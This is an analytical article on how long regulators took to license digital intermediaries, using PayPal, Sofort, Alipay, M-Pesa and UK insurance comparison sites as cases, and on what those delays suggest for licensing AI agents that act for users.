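# How long regulators took to license new digital intermediaries, and what that predicts for AI agents

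## What reclassification means and how the delay is measured

A digital intermediary is a business that uses software to compare, arrange, pay for or execute deals between customers and suppliers. Examples include payment processors, price comparison sites, ride-hailing companies, crypto exchanges and robo-advisers (online services that manage investments by algorithm). Firms of each kind often began by arguing that the licensing rules for older trades did not cover them, because they only supplied technology. Regulators decided otherwise, in some places at once and in others after more than a decade. A reclassification is an official decision that puts a business inside a licensing regime it claimed to be outside. How long such decisions take now matters for a newer kind of intermediary, the AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying, paying or switching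 accounts.

### Licences and the perimeter

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The authority that grants it usually attaches conditions, such as minimum capital or vetting of managers, and can revoke it. In the United Kingdom, section 19 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* bars anyone from carrying on a "regulated activity" unless they are authorised or exempt. Breaking this rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to *PERG 8.23 Regulated activities*, part of the guidance for firms from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. Certain agreements that an unlicensed firm makes could also be unenforceable under the Act, as could agreements that a licensed firm makes as a result of the unlicensed firm's activities, according to the FCA's *PERG 2.2 Introduction*.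 A bank that takes customers from an unlicensed middleman therefore has its own reason to check whether the middleman needs a licence.

The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need a licence and those that do not. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, meets the FCA every year to discuss it. HM Treasury (2026) and section 22 of the Act both describe the perimeter in terms of activities. Whatever its main trade, a firm is inside if it does something of a specified kind, normally in relation to a specified kind of investment, "by way of business". A supermarket that sells insurance is inside the perimeter for that part of its work, while a company that writes payroll software for a bank is outside. The Treasury can change the meaning of "by way of business" and has done so, which is why the FCA's *PERG 2.3 The business element* notes that the test differs from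 one activity to another.

The regulator interprets this boundary but cannot change it alone. In 2026 the FCA asked the government to act on 15 areas where it thought the perimeter needed changing. The Treasury had used its own power to change the perimeter that February, when its order on crypto added seven regulated activities, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA Perimeter Report 2026* (2026). Changes that need ministers can take years. For example, the FCA says that problems with the regime for appointed representatives, which are firms that trade under the responsibility of a licensed one, were first raised publicly in September 2020. The FCA tightened its own policies in 2022, and in February 2026 the Treasury consulted on the reforms that need legislation.

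A new middleman can plausibly claim to be only a technology provider because lists of regulated activities describe whole transactions, such as lending or dealing, and software breaks transactions into pieces. The middleman may never own the product, hold the customer's money or sign the contract. Licensed firms also routinely buy software from suppliers that are not thought to need a banking licence, and it is hard to tell when a supplier has begun to do the licensed firm's job. The FCA's informal advice to firms, as Mondaq's *The FCA's Innovation Insights Report* summarises it, is that this depends on the nature of the arrangements and the activities undertaken. Its April 2026 consultation on crypto took the same line. Vixio's *The UK's Crypto Perimeter Clarification* (2026) describes the approach as substance over form, in which a trade label such as "exchange" does not settle the matter.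 PwC's *FCA redraws crypto regulatory perimeter* (2026) says the FCA wants firms to ask whether the activity is a regulated one, whether it happens in the UK, and whether it is a business.

### One invented business, three outcomes

Suppose a fictional company, Ferrant, offers an app that moves a household's savings to whichever bank pays the best interest. After the user agrees once, the software compares rates every week, opens accounts and sends the transfer instructions. The banks pay Ferrant a commission. When an official asks about a licence, Ferrant replies that it writes software and that the banks, which take the deposits, are already licensed.

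The regulator may find that an existing licence applies. For example, the money may be held overnight in an account in Ferrant's name, in a country that already requires a licence for transmitting money. Ferrant must then apply for the licence, change the product or close. No new law is needed, and in legal theory Ferrant had to have the licence from its first day of trading. The delay to the licence duty is therefore zero, even if two years passed before any official pointed out the duty.

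Alternatively, officials may conclude that no existing activity covers choosing and switching accounts for someone else, and that the law needs a new one. The legislature then adds "savings switching" to the list. This takes a draft, a consultation, a vote, a starting date and some months for firms to apply, and Ferrant trades lawfully without a licence until the starting date.

The regulator may also accept Ferrant's account of itself, or never publish a view, and Ferrant carries on without a licence duty. This is not reclassification, though Ferrant may be reclassified later, after a scandal or an election. If that has not happened when observation ends, the case is censored, meaning that only a minimum delay is known. For example, if Ferrant opened in January 2011 and still had no licence duty in December 2026, the delay would be recorded as "at least 15 years and 11 months". Leaving such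 cases out of an average makes regulators look faster than they are.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The emergence date is the date on which the first commercial service of its kind opened to the public, not the date the company was founded or began a private trial. Other starting points are defensible. A 2016 proposal on Oxford Law Blogs treated data on start-up investment as an index of the need for regulation. Under that approach, the delay would be measured from when investors arrived, whether or not the service was open to the public.

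Four events can stop the clock:

- The official position is the first public statement by a regulator or court on whether existing law covers the new business.
- The rule is adopted when a rule or statute covering the business is formally made.
- The licence duty begins on the date from which operating without a licence or registration is unlawful in a given jurisdiction.
- The first licence is the date on which the first firm of the kind receives one.

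"Regulatory lag" on its own means the time from the emergence date to the licence duty. In the version of Ferrant's story where the legislature creates a new category, Ferrant was founded in January 2009, opened to the public in January 2011 and signed up its 100,000th customer in January 2014.

| Clock starts at | Official position, June 2013 | Rule adopted, March 2016 | First licence, September 2017 | Licence duty, January 2018 |
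|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding, January 2009 | 4 years 5 months | 7 years 2 months | 8 years 8 months | 9 years |
| Opening to the public, January 2011 | 2 years 5 months | 5 years 2 months | 6 years 8 months | 7 years |
| 100,000th customer, January 2014 | 7 months early | 2 years 2 months | 3 years 8 months | 4 years |

The same history can therefore show a regulator anywhere from seven months ahead of the market to nine years behind it, depending on how the delay is measured. In Ferrant's case, the first licence comes before the duty because the regulator opened applications early. The first licence can just as easily come after the duty, when a regulator lets existing firms trade while it considers their applications.

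Delays in real cases vary just as widely depending on where the measurement ends. Exchange-traded funds are investment funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange. In the United States, they at first needed individual exemptions from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Robertson (2023), in *For Regulators, It's All About Timing*, dates the first exemption to the early 1990s and the general rule to September 2019. The SEC accommodated the product quickly if the delay is measured to the first exemption, but took about a quarter of a century longer to adopt the rule.

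*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about robots, defines the end of the lag as a substantive response, such as a change in an enforceable obligation or the opening of a formal review. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. By that test, the regulator's June 2013 statement about Ferrant would not have ended the lag.

The measured delay depends on the jurisdiction as much as on the date. The first-mover lag is the lag in whichever jurisdiction acted first, while the named-jurisdiction lag is the lag in a country chosen in advance. If a neighbouring country had required licences for savings switching from January 2013, the first-mover lag would be two years, but the named-jurisdiction lag for Ferrant's home market would still be seven. Because the first-mover lag is the minimum over many countries, it tends to look short even when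 most governments are slow.

### Earlier attempts to measure the delay

In notes dated June 2013, Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and essayist, distinguished regulatory delay from regulatory lag, which discussions of slow government often conflate. Regulatory delay is the time a feasible technology waits because the law requires someone's permission first. Regulatory lag is the time between a technology becoming feasible and a rule made in reaction to it. New drugs face delay, while software faces lag because it mostly needs no permission. Branwen measures both from the point of feasibility, which usually comes before the first commercial service.

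Branwen looked for numbers and found that almost all research modelled lags inside heavily regulated industries. One of the few figures came from a 1979 study of car insurance, in which price changes took 11 months in US states without price regulation and 21 months in states with it. That measures how fast prices adjust under a rule, which has little to do with how fast a rule arrives, so Branwen estimated some cases directly.

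Computer hacking was one example. In the mid-1960s, enthusiasts worked out how to trick the telephone network into giving them free calls, and in 1971 Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak were selling devices that did this. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, and serious enforcement is usually dated to Operation Sundevil, a Secret Service investigation that became public in 1990. Branwen called this a delay of decades. By these dates, the delay was 15 years from the 1971 sales to the statute, or about 25 years from the discovery to the raids.

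High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities within fractions of a second, is harder to date. Branwen wrote that it became possible in 1998, stayed marginal until 2005 and became controversial after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. At the time of the notes Germany had legislated and the US Congress had not, so the American case was censored at 15, eight or three years, depending on whether the count starts in 1998, 2005 or 2010. The SEC, however, published new rules for halting trade in individual shares on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash. Branwen thought the early SEC changes did little about the underlying issue, which is a judgment about what a rule must achieve before it counts. The general conclusion, that governments respond on the scale of political cycles, is only a reasonable first guess, because it rests on a handful of examples that Branwen picked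 and dated from press reports and legal papers.

Legal scholars had by then been writing for years about the pacing problem, the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, examined the familiar image of law racing to catch up. Larry Downes, in a 2009 book quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), proposed a law that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The pacing problem is usually discussed alongside the Collingridge dilemma, from 1980. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises it, intervention is possible early on, when a technology's effects are uncertain, and costly later, when they are clear and the technology is entrenched.

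These arguments describe a mechanism and illustrate it with cases. Downes's law doesn't specify the length of the lag, so it cannot distinguish two years from twenty. Since then, writers have largely repeated the idea by citing earlier work. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) calls the lag of law behind technology a "classic pattern" and cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant, whose 2011 chapter on the growing gap between the two is a standard reference. Researchers have tested one part of the argument quantitatively, the claim that American rulemaking has "ossified" under its own procedures. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) analysed rules at the US Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990 and found the evidence for a serious or widespread problem "mixed at best". The study covers one department and only rules that officials had already decided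 to propose, so it leaves out the years before an agency decides to act.

*RegTech and Predictive Lawmaking* (Bagby and Packin, 2021), first circulated in 2020, comes closer to a definition of the delay, which it calls "RegLag". The term is broader than the older "law lag" because the cause need not be a new technology. In the published abstract, the delay runs from the "detectable initiation" of an activity that could be regulated to an "effective regulatory response". In Bagby and Packin's own summary, *Closing the "RegLag" Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation*, it ends when a response is "announced or adopted". For Ferrant, the gap between adoption and effect is 22 months. The summary also covers only activities that end up being regulated, so it excludes businesses to which no regulation ever applied.

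Bagby and Packin mainly examine why regulators are slow. They list missing statutory powers, disputes between agencies over jurisdiction, political resistance, small budgets and lack of expertise. They propose that agencies use technology to spot new activities sooner. Their list of causes can help explain a measured delay, but it contains no durations.

*Innovation Inundation*, an essay written in reply to Robertson's work, objects to the word "lag". It puts the time for a careful US federal rule at 18 to 24 months, sometimes longer, and argues that some financial firms now exploit that interval, racing to become indispensable before a rule can arrive. If so, the firms are partly responsible for the delay. In her cases, Robertson found that regulators' options shrink as a market grows, but she found no simple rule for when it is too late to act, even within US securities law. Two lags of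 equal length can therefore leave regulators with different options.

Systematic data are scarce, and the available figures cover only parts of the process. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* reports a median of 13 months for US federal rules from proposal to completion, but times vary widely. The air office of the Environmental Protection Agency typically needs two and a half years for a significant rule, and the four rules that the workplace safety agency issued in the period studied took a decade on average. All of these figures count from the proposal, by which time regulators have mostly decided whether to act. *The Impact of US Medical Product Regulatory Complexity on Innovation* (Daizadeh, 2022) describes the typical time from a new statute to agency guidance as "currently unknown".

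A small independent project, Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond*, has tried to follow the whole path for AI by recording four dates for each of 90 documented failures or vulnerabilities: first publication, first non-binding framework, binding law, and the point at which an enforcement body could act. Only nine of the 90 have reached the last stage. Those nine took a median of 2,032 days, about five and a half years, and ranged from 65 days to more than eight years. The shortest was a recall of Waymo's driverless cars, over which a regulator already had authority. Because the other 81 cases are still open, the median doesn't estimate how long a typical case will take.

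### Reference class and base rate

There is no comprehensive dataset, so a forecast about a new kind of intermediary has to start from a few past cases with known dates. A reference class is the set of past cases treated as similar enough to a new case to predict it. Ferrant's reference class might be all digital intermediaries or only those that move customers' money, and the choice can change the forecast.

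A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in the reference class. If six of ten comparable businesses faced a licence duty within seven years of opening, a forecaster would start with a 60 per cent chance of the same for Ferrant, then adjust for whatever makes Ferrant unusual.

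## Payment processors, from 1999

Online payment processors are the starting point for any base rate for digital intermediaries because they were trading before any of the others. A payment processor collects money from a buyer's card or bank account and passes it to the seller. PayPal, the best-known early example, opened to the public in October 1999, and within a year two American states had accused it of illegal banking. It later became a licensed money transmitter in much of the United States and a bank in Luxembourg.

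The starting date is debatable. Counting from 1994, when the internet payment service First Virtual opened, would add five years to the American delays. PayPal is a more useful starting point because it reached a mass market. It began with 24 experimental users, according to a July 2002 news report reproduced by PayPal (2002), and had 15.4 million accounts by the end of March 2002.

### Bank, money transmitter or neither

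To pay someone, a PayPal user typed in the recipient's email address and an amount, then chose a credit card, a bank account or an existing PayPal balance to pay from. PayPal usually credited the recipient at once. The recipient could move the money to a bank, ask for a cheque, spend it with a PayPal debit card, or leave it with PayPal for a later payment.

The balances that people left with PayPal caused most of the legal trouble. A bank accepts money that it must repay on demand, and meanwhile lends or invests it on its own account. A PayPal balance looked much like a bank deposit to its owner, and until early 2002 PayPal kept the interest on the balances it held.

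A money transmitter, such as Western Union, accepts money from one person to deliver it to another. It does not lend the money and owes it only until delivery. State licences therefore require less than a bank charter does. They typically require a bond, some minimum capital, safe investments for customers' money and regular reports. PayPal fitted the description of a transmitter when it sent a payment straight on to the recipient's bank, but less well when it held the money for months.

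PayPal could also plausibly call itself neither. Only banks could join the card associations and the American network for transfers between bank accounts, so banks moved all the money while PayPal sent instructions and recorded who owned what. PayPal's *S-1* (2002), a June share prospectus, described the company as solely an agent and custodian for its customers.

### PayPal and the American states

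More than 40 states regulated money transmitters, cheque sellers or similar businesses, mostly under statutes older than the commercial internet, and no court had applied those statutes to an online service. PayPal believed only a few of these statutes covered it. From May 2000, seven months after opening, it contacted regulators or filed applications in the 36 jurisdictions where it considered its position most doubtful, according to PayPal's *10-K405*, its annual report from March 2002. Nine states replied in writing that the service, as PayPal had described it, needed no licence from them, and eight did not reply.

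On 18 July 2000 the New York State Banking Department wrote that keeping payment money on account for future use "constitutes illegal banking", and that PayPal should not offer the option to New Yorkers. Louisiana's Office of Financial Institutions took the same view on 15 August. California and Idaho asked whether PayPal was a bank but did not decide. Judging by these letters, regulators took their first official position nine months after launch. But the letters went to PayPal's lawyers, and the risk of a shutdown reached the news only in February 2002, so a position became widely known about two years and four months after launch.

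PayPal kept customer balances but changed their legal form. In November 2000 it began offering American customers a money market fund whose shares they owned directly. In August 2001 it rewrote its user agreement so that it held other balances as the customer's agent, in accounts at three banks, and could not lend the money or use it itself. New York repeated its objection in January 2001 and on 13 February 2002.

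Louisiana went further, directing PayPal in a letter on 7 February 2002 to stop transmitting money for the state's residents and businesses, at least until the two sides resolved the banking question. Louisianans had sent only 0.9 per cent of PayPal's payment volume in 2001, but the company was about to hold its initial public offering. Six days after the letter, Louisiana's staff told PayPal that it could continue for the time being, and the offering closed on 21 February.

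In September 2001 PayPal asked the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits, for a legal opinion, and the FDIC replied on 15 February 2002. It concluded that PayPal's customers would each be insured for up to $100,000 on money that PayPal placed in pooled bank accounts, if PayPal met certain conditions. The FDIC said that PayPal was not a bank under the federal insurance statute, and for that reason declined to decide whether it was taking deposits. Press reports gave more weight to the FDIC's conclusion that PayPal "does not physically handle or hold funds", which the news site AccessWDUN quoted from an excerpt that PayPal had released to reassure investors. American Banker's *In Brief* noted that the opinion did not cover PayPal's money market fund or its own liabilities. The FDIC was interpreting only the federal statute, so any state could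 still find that PayPal was a bank under its own law.

PayPal then applied for transmitter licences in many states. By mid-March 2002 it had three, from Oregon, West Virginia and Maryland. By mid-June it had applied in 26 jurisdictions and listed nine licences. Louisiana and Idaho granted licences in March without ruling on the banking question. On 7 June New York's Banking Department concluded that PayPal was "not currently engaged in illegal banking" and encouraged it to apply for a transmitter licence. Because PayPal had redesigned its balances twice by then, New York's change of mind does not settle whether the 1999 service was legal.

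California required a licence only for sending money abroad. PayPal suspended those transfers while its application was pending and received the licence on 24 September 2002, according to the California Department of Financial Institutions (2005). Three years later it paid the department $225,000 to settle alleged violations involving unapproved receipts and incomplete reports.

PayPal's history in these states matches the version of Ferrant's story in which an existing licence applies, so the regulatory lag is zero where a state's statute covered the service. Even so, the company grew from 824,000 accounts to 15.4 million in the two years to March 2002 with few or no licences, and by June 2002 no regulator had told it to expect a fine. Most of this chronology comes from PayPal's own filings. The company had an interest in presenting the dispute as nearly over, but it could be held liable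 for misleading investors, and it quoted the hostile letters directly.

A federal rule of August 1999 also required money transmitters and similar businesses to register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency, by the end of 2001. PayPal had filed by March 2002, although FinCEN had published no guidance on internet payments. Registration required only a filing, and FinCEN did not vet applicants as a licensing authority would.

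A decade later, Square, which let small traders take card payments on a phone, still started without the licences it needed. In 2013 Florida fined it $507,000 and Illinois sent it a cease-and-desist order. PaymentsJournal's *Florida fines Square over money transmitter license* (2013) reported that Florida regulators had learned that Square was operating unlicensed as early as February 2010.

PayPal still holds its transmitter licences state by state. PayPal (2025) announced in December that it had applied to Utah and the FDIC to set up an industrial bank, a type of bank that commercial companies may own, so that it could lend to small businesses. The FDIC had approved very few such applications in two decades, but it conditionally approved four from other companies in the first half of 2026, according to Goodwin's *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty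 Business Models* (2026).

### Three European directives

The European Union began legislating before PayPal existed. Its E-Money Directive of September 2000 grew out of a 1998 proposal written for prepaid cards and early digital cash. The directive defined electronic money as a claim on the issuer that is stored on an electronic device, issued only in return for funds of at least equal value, and accepted as payment by other businesses. An issuer needed €1 million of initial capital, compared with €5 million for a bank, and had to keep customers' money in safe assets.

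Member states had until 27 April 2002 to bring the directive into force, and the UK's regime started that day. PayPal had been serving Europeans from the United States, and its legal status was unclear. Within weeks of the UK regime starting, it told investors that it expected to apply for a British licence. The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, supervised it as an e-money issuer from 2004, according to Finextra's *PayPal gets banking licence in Europe*.

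PayPal soon wanted to do more than its e-money status allowed. It could not sell its services directly to merchants in individual countries and had to run European sales from the UK, as The Paypers' *PayPal granted banking license in Europe* (2007) explained. In May 2007, when it had more than 35 million European accounts, PayPal (2007) announced that Luxembourg had granted it a bank licence, effective from 2 July. The blog post *Paypal upgrades from e-money issuer to bank license* (2007) called this a success for the E-Money Directive, which had let a newcomer into the market without the full set of banking rules. Luxembourg did not reclassify PayPal, since the company had sought the bank licence itself. PayPal then offered much the same service as a bank in Europe and as a money transmitter in the United States.

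The first Payment Services Directive, adopted in November 2007 and in force across the EU from November 2009, created a licence for firms that handle payments without taking deposits or issuing electronic money. Many of these "payment institutions" came from established trades such as money remittance and card processing, so there is no obvious date from which to measure how long regulators took to license them.

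The first Payment Services Directive exempted commercial agents acting for a payer or a payee, and some countries extended the exemption to online marketplaces that acted for both. Firms often decided for themselves that they were exempt, and some appear to have redesigned their businesses to avoid the rules, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the second Payment Services Directive. Under the second directive, a platform acting for both sides is exempt only if it never possesses or controls the money. Firms relying on certain exemptions must also notify a regulator, which can check whether they qualify.

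The second directive also covered payment initiation services, which the first had not. These services start a payment, at the user's request, from an account the user holds with another provider, usually a bank. The German service Sofort had offered this since about 2005. A shopper chose Sofort at an online shop's checkout and named their bank. Sofort's software connected to the bank's online service, and the shopper authorised a transfer with their usual login details and a one-time code. Sofort then told the shop the payment was on its way, so the shop could send the goods before the money arrived. The money went from the shopper's bank to the shop's bank without passing through Sofort.

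Holding balances had made PayPal look like a bank, but Sofort held none. Its risks lay in how it handled login details and in who would bear the loss from an unauthorised payment. Many banks told customers never to share their login details. The directive created a lighter licence and a right of access. A firm that only initiates payments needs €50,000 of initial capital and professional indemnity insurance or a similar guarantee, but has no continuing capital requirement. Banks must let licensed firms rely on the banks' own login procedures. An AI agent that instructs a user's bank to pay a shop, and never holds the money, may fit the same category under this directive or under the successor rules in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

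The Commission proposed the second directive in July 2013. The EU adopted it in November 2015, and it took effect on 13 January 2018, 12 to 13 years after Sofort started. Firms already initiating payments before 12 January 2016 could continue under the older rules until September 2019. The E-Money Directive, by contrast, had taken effect two and a half years after PayPal's launch, largely because its drafters had started writing it for a different product.

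### Alipay and M-Pesa

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, set up Alipay as a separate business in December 2004, about a year after it began using the service on its shopping site, Taobao. Alipay held the buyer's money until the goods arrived, then released it to the seller. China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, published draft licensing rules for payment companies in June 2005 but did not finalise them. In June 2010 it issued its Measures for the Administration of Payment Services by Non-Financial Institutions, which took effect on 1 September 2010 and gave existing firms a year to obtain a licence or stop.

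A nationwide licence required registered capital of 100 million yuan. The central bank granted the first 27 licences in May 2011, including one to Alipay. Alibaba had by then moved Alipay into a separate Chinese-owned company, arguing that foreign ownership would endanger the licence. Yahoo, one of Alibaba's largest shareholders, said it learned of the transfer only afterwards.

The Central Bank of Kenya gave the mobile operator Safaricom a letter of no objection to M-Pesa in February 2007, the month before the service opened. M-Pesa lets people hand cash to a local shopkeeper, receive credit on their phone and send it to others by text message. The central bank reasoned that this was not banking, because customers' money sat in a trust account at a commercial bank and Safaricom could neither lend it nor keep the interest. PayPal had reached a similar arrangement only after two redesigns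 and a dispute with four states.

Kenya enacted its National Payment System Act in December 2011, and the regulations that gave it practical effect followed in August 2014. M-Pesa therefore operated for years with the regulator's knowledge and consent but without a licence. If the lag is measured to the date a licence became compulsory, this looks the same as neglect. The Philippines had mobile money from 2001, so the M-Pesa dates show only the lag in Kenya, not the lag since mobile money first appeared.

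### The dates side by side

The table measures time from the launch of the service named in each row. Where the first official statement was a draft law, the table uses the draft's date as the date of the official position.

| Jurisdiction and starting point | Official position | Rule adopted | Licence duty | First licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states: PayPal, October 1999 | July 2000, by private letter (9 months); in the news by February 2002 (2 years 4 months) | Existing state laws | October 1999, where state law applied (zero) | By March 2002 (at most 2 years 5 months) |
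| US federal government: PayPal, October 1999 | February 2002, on deposit insurance only (2 years 4 months) | August 1999 (2 months early) | End of 2001, registration only (2 years 2 months) | None |
| EU, e-money: PayPal, October 1999 | 1998 proposal (before launch) | September 2000 (11 months) | April 2002 (2 years 6 months) | PayPal's own, 2004 (4 to 5 years) |
| EU, payment initiation: Sofort, about 2005 | July 2013 proposal (about 8 years) | November 2015 (about 10 years) | January 2018 (12 to 13 years); September 2019 for older firms (about 14 years) | From January 2018 (12 to 13 years) |
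| China: Alipay, December 2004 | June 2005 draft (6 months) | June 2010 (5 years 6 months) | September 2010 (5 years 9 months); September 2011 for existing firms (6 years 9 months) | May 2011 (6 years 5 months) |
| Kenya: M-Pesa, March 2007 | February 2007 (1 month early) | December 2011 (4 years 9 months) | December 2011 by the Act (4 years 9 months), or August 2014 by the regulations (7 years 5 months) | None at launch; letter of no objection, February 2007 |

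## Price comparison sites, from 2002

A price comparison site gathers quotes from many suppliers and shows them to a customer side by side. Like Sofort, it never holds the customer's money. Within about three years of the first one opening, sites comparing insurance in the UK needed a licence, but the firms misread what the licence required for much longer. The same sites also compare loans and gas tariffs, which fall under other laws, so their history shows how much the delay depends on the law and how much on the type of business.

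### How a site earns its commission

A customer who wants car insurance answers one set of questions about the car, the drivers and the cover. The site passes the answers to the insurers and brokers on its panel and lists the prices that come back. When the customer chooses one, the site sends them to that company's own pages to buy. The site is free for customers and earns a commission from the insurer or broker, usually for each policy sold. *Digital comparison tools* (2017), by the UK competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), uses a broader definition that includes tools for switching provider or buying as well as comparing.

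A site can need authorisation even if it is free to customers. An insurance intermediary in the UK needs authorisation if it works for remuneration and by way of business, and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) interpreted both conditions broadly. Under the FSA's *Guidance on Insurance Mediation Activities*, a website that gives free advice and earns commission can still be a business. The FSA thought that someone who introduces customers to a broker, and does not care whether they buy, is probably outside the rules. It expected this to be the case where the introducer's pay does not depend on the volume of sales. A site that earns money on each policy sold has an interest in whether customers buy, so it is unlikely to be outside the rules on this ground.

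### Introducing, arranging and advising

Comparison firms described their work as introducing customers to insurers. UK law has no regulated activity called "introducing", so the legal question is whether an introduction counts as arranging, which is regulated.

A firm can arrange insurance in two ways. The first is to bring about a policy, which means there would have been no policy without the firm's involvement. One of the FSA's examples is filling in a proposal form with the customer and sending it to the insurer. The second is to make arrangements "with a view to" policies. This includes a standing relationship in which the firm sends customers to an insurer or broker, even if a particular customer would have bought anyway. Suggesting that a friend see a broker, with no prior agreement with that broker, is not arranging, and neither is leaving leaflets in a vet's waiting room.

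Some introducers of other investments can rely on an exclusion, but Parliament made it unavailable for insurance. An otherwise unregulated business may give customers insurance information that is incidental to its trade, so a dentist can mention dental insurance but not pet insurance. Another exclusion covers firms that only provide a means of communication, such as internet service providers. Comparison sites qualify for neither of these last two exclusions, because insurance is their trade and they do more than carry messages.

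Advising means giving an opinion on the merits of a particular policy. Telling someone to buy ABC Insurers' motor policy is advice, while telling them to get motor insurance is not. Questionnaires are harder to classify. If a site asks only for facts and then lists every matching policy neutrally, the FSA treated the result as information. If the questions include opinions, or the site picks out one match, it may be advising. The FSA's *Selling of general insurance policies through price comparison websites* (2011) later gave examples, including star ratings that favour one policy over a similar one, a "pick of the best" label, and a best-buy table that steers customers to a product based on their requirements.

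The FSA's conduct rules imposed heavier duties as a firm moved from one role to the next.

| Role | What the site does | Main duties to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing only | Points the customer to an insurer or broker, with no standing arrangement | Few or none under the insurance rules |
| Arranging | Collects details, compares policies and links to the seller for a commission | Take reasonable steps so that customers buy only policies they could claim on; make clear what they must disclose; state their demands and needs; explain how to complain |
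| Advising | Recommends a particular policy | All of the above, plus reasonable care that the advice is suitable, and written reasons for it |

### A licence duty written for brokers

Confused.com, which the insurer Admiral launched in 2002, is usually counted as the first UK site to compare car insurance. That December the EU adopted the Insurance Mediation Directive, which required member states to register insurance intermediaries. The directive was aimed at brokers and agents, but its definition of mediation also covered introducing customers and other work done before a contract is signed.

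The UK implemented the directive mainly by widening the scope of activities it already regulated. The FSA had supervised intermediaries only where they dealt in life policies. Orders made in 2003 extended arranging and advising to general insurance, which includes car, home and travel cover, from 14 January 2005. The FSA's guidance on the change dealt mostly with brokers, advisers and people who sold insurance on the side, such as vets. But the FSA also listed websites and interactive systems among the ways of giving advice, and thought that electronic decision trees raised no new problem.

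The lag from the first site to the licence duty was therefore two to three years, depending on the month in 2002 when Confused.com opened. For Sofort and the other payment initiation services, it was 12 to 13 years. Insurance was faster partly because the EU happened to be rewriting its rules for insurance intermediaries when comparison sites appeared. The UK also defined regulated business by activity, so the duty applied to comparison sites without officials having to notice them.

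But because nobody had named the sites, their status remained debatable. In January 2008, three years after the duty began, the law blog InsureReinsure described it as only "arguable" that some of them were arranging insurance, and noted that the conduct rules for electronic introductions predated the sites' dominance.

### What the regulator found, 2006 to 2014

The FSA looked at comparison sites in 2006 and 2007 and decided only to keep watching the market. Meanwhile the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA), whose members compete with the sites and so had an interest in finding fault, complained that customers misunderstood the policies and the sites' regulatory status, and that the sites were in effect giving advice. Out-Law's *Insurance aggregation sites can be unfair, says regulator* reports that the FSA acted after BIBA published research on the problems. The market had also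 grown. Ball's *FSA targets aggregators* cites a market researcher's estimate that almost a quarter of the private motor policies sold in 2007 came through comparison sites.

The FSA published its first substantial review in May 2008. It checked whether 17 insurance comparison sites encouraged customers to look beyond price, made the excess clear (the part of a claim that the customer pays), and had systems that passed on accurate information. The FSA (2008) reported that all 17 firms had the authorisation they needed, but that the quality of their information was mixed. Some sites did not show the assumptions behind their quotes, some displayed incorrect or outdated details, and some gave a misleading impression of how much of the market they covered. On one site, customers learned what the policy covered only after committing to buy it.

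For a follow-up published that November, the FSA visited firms that together made more than half of the sector's sales. Many had improved significantly, though the FSA still wanted firms to make excesses and assumptions clearer. Both exercises concerned the information customers saw and did not establish whether the firms understood which regulated activity they were carrying on.

Between June and September 2010, the FSA reviewed 19 firms and their business models. All the comparison firms in the sample had permission to arrange insurance, but only one thought it might be doing more than introducing customers to authorised firms. The FSA concluded that their services were likely to amount to arranging, and that some firms might also be advising without knowing it.

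Because of this misunderstanding, all the firms left it to the insurer or broker to check that customers had disclosed their risks and to produce the statement of demands and needs, although the rules did not let an intermediary delegate that statement. Sites filled in some answers in advance, for example by assuming that a driver had no relevant convictions. A customer who missed the assumption could buy a policy and later have a claim refused. To check how well their questionnaires matched insurers' criteria, the firms only had their own staff run quotes. The FSA thought the firms had designed their systems to maximise revenue, with too little regard for the rules.

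The review also found unlicensed businesses, which were "white label" hosts rather than the main comparison sites. These hosts put another company's comparison tool on their own websites, often under both firms' names. Some were authorised or traded under an authorised firm's responsibility, but others appeared to have neither authorisation nor an exemption. The FSA warned companies supplying the tools that they could be aiding a criminal offence if they knowingly continued to serve unlicensed hosts. It suggested that suppliers make authorisation a condition of the contract and check the public register regularly.

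The FSA published draft guidance in June 2011, about six years and five months after the duty began. The draft was its first detailed public account of why comparison sites fell within the rules. It received 15 responses, most of them favourable, and the FSA issued the final version in October. The guidance was the regulator's opinion and did not bind the courts, and in it the FSA wrote only that the sites were "likely" to be arranging.

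Insurance Times reported the FSA's estimate that following the guidance would cost the sector about £700,000 at first and £500,000 a year afterwards. A firm with more than 100 staff would pay about £90,000 and then £70,000 a year. The FSA expected that some firms might sell up or leave the market "when firms fully realise the requirements that exist for them". The costs were small next to the larger sites' advertising budgets, so cost alone does not explain why those sites had not already complied.

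After the FCA replaced the FSA, it reviewed 14 sites between December 2013 and April 2014, according to Alliance News' *FCA says insurance price comparison websites fail to meet expectations*. The review concentrated on home, motor and travel insurance, the products people most often bought through these sites. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Price comparison websites in the general insurance sector* (2014), some firms had not followed the 2011 guidance, some were unclear about their role in the sale, and some had not disclosed their links with brokers or insurers. The FCA published these findings in July 2014, nine and a half years after the duty began.

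The reviews used different samples and asked different questions, so they cannot be used to tell whether compliance rose or fell. But they do show that the date a licence becomes compulsory is a poor guide to when customers are protected. By May 2008 every site the FSA examined was properly on the register, so a researcher counting licences would have recorded the transition as complete. Authorisation still let the FSA visit the firms, test their systems and tell them what to change without asking Parliament for new powers.

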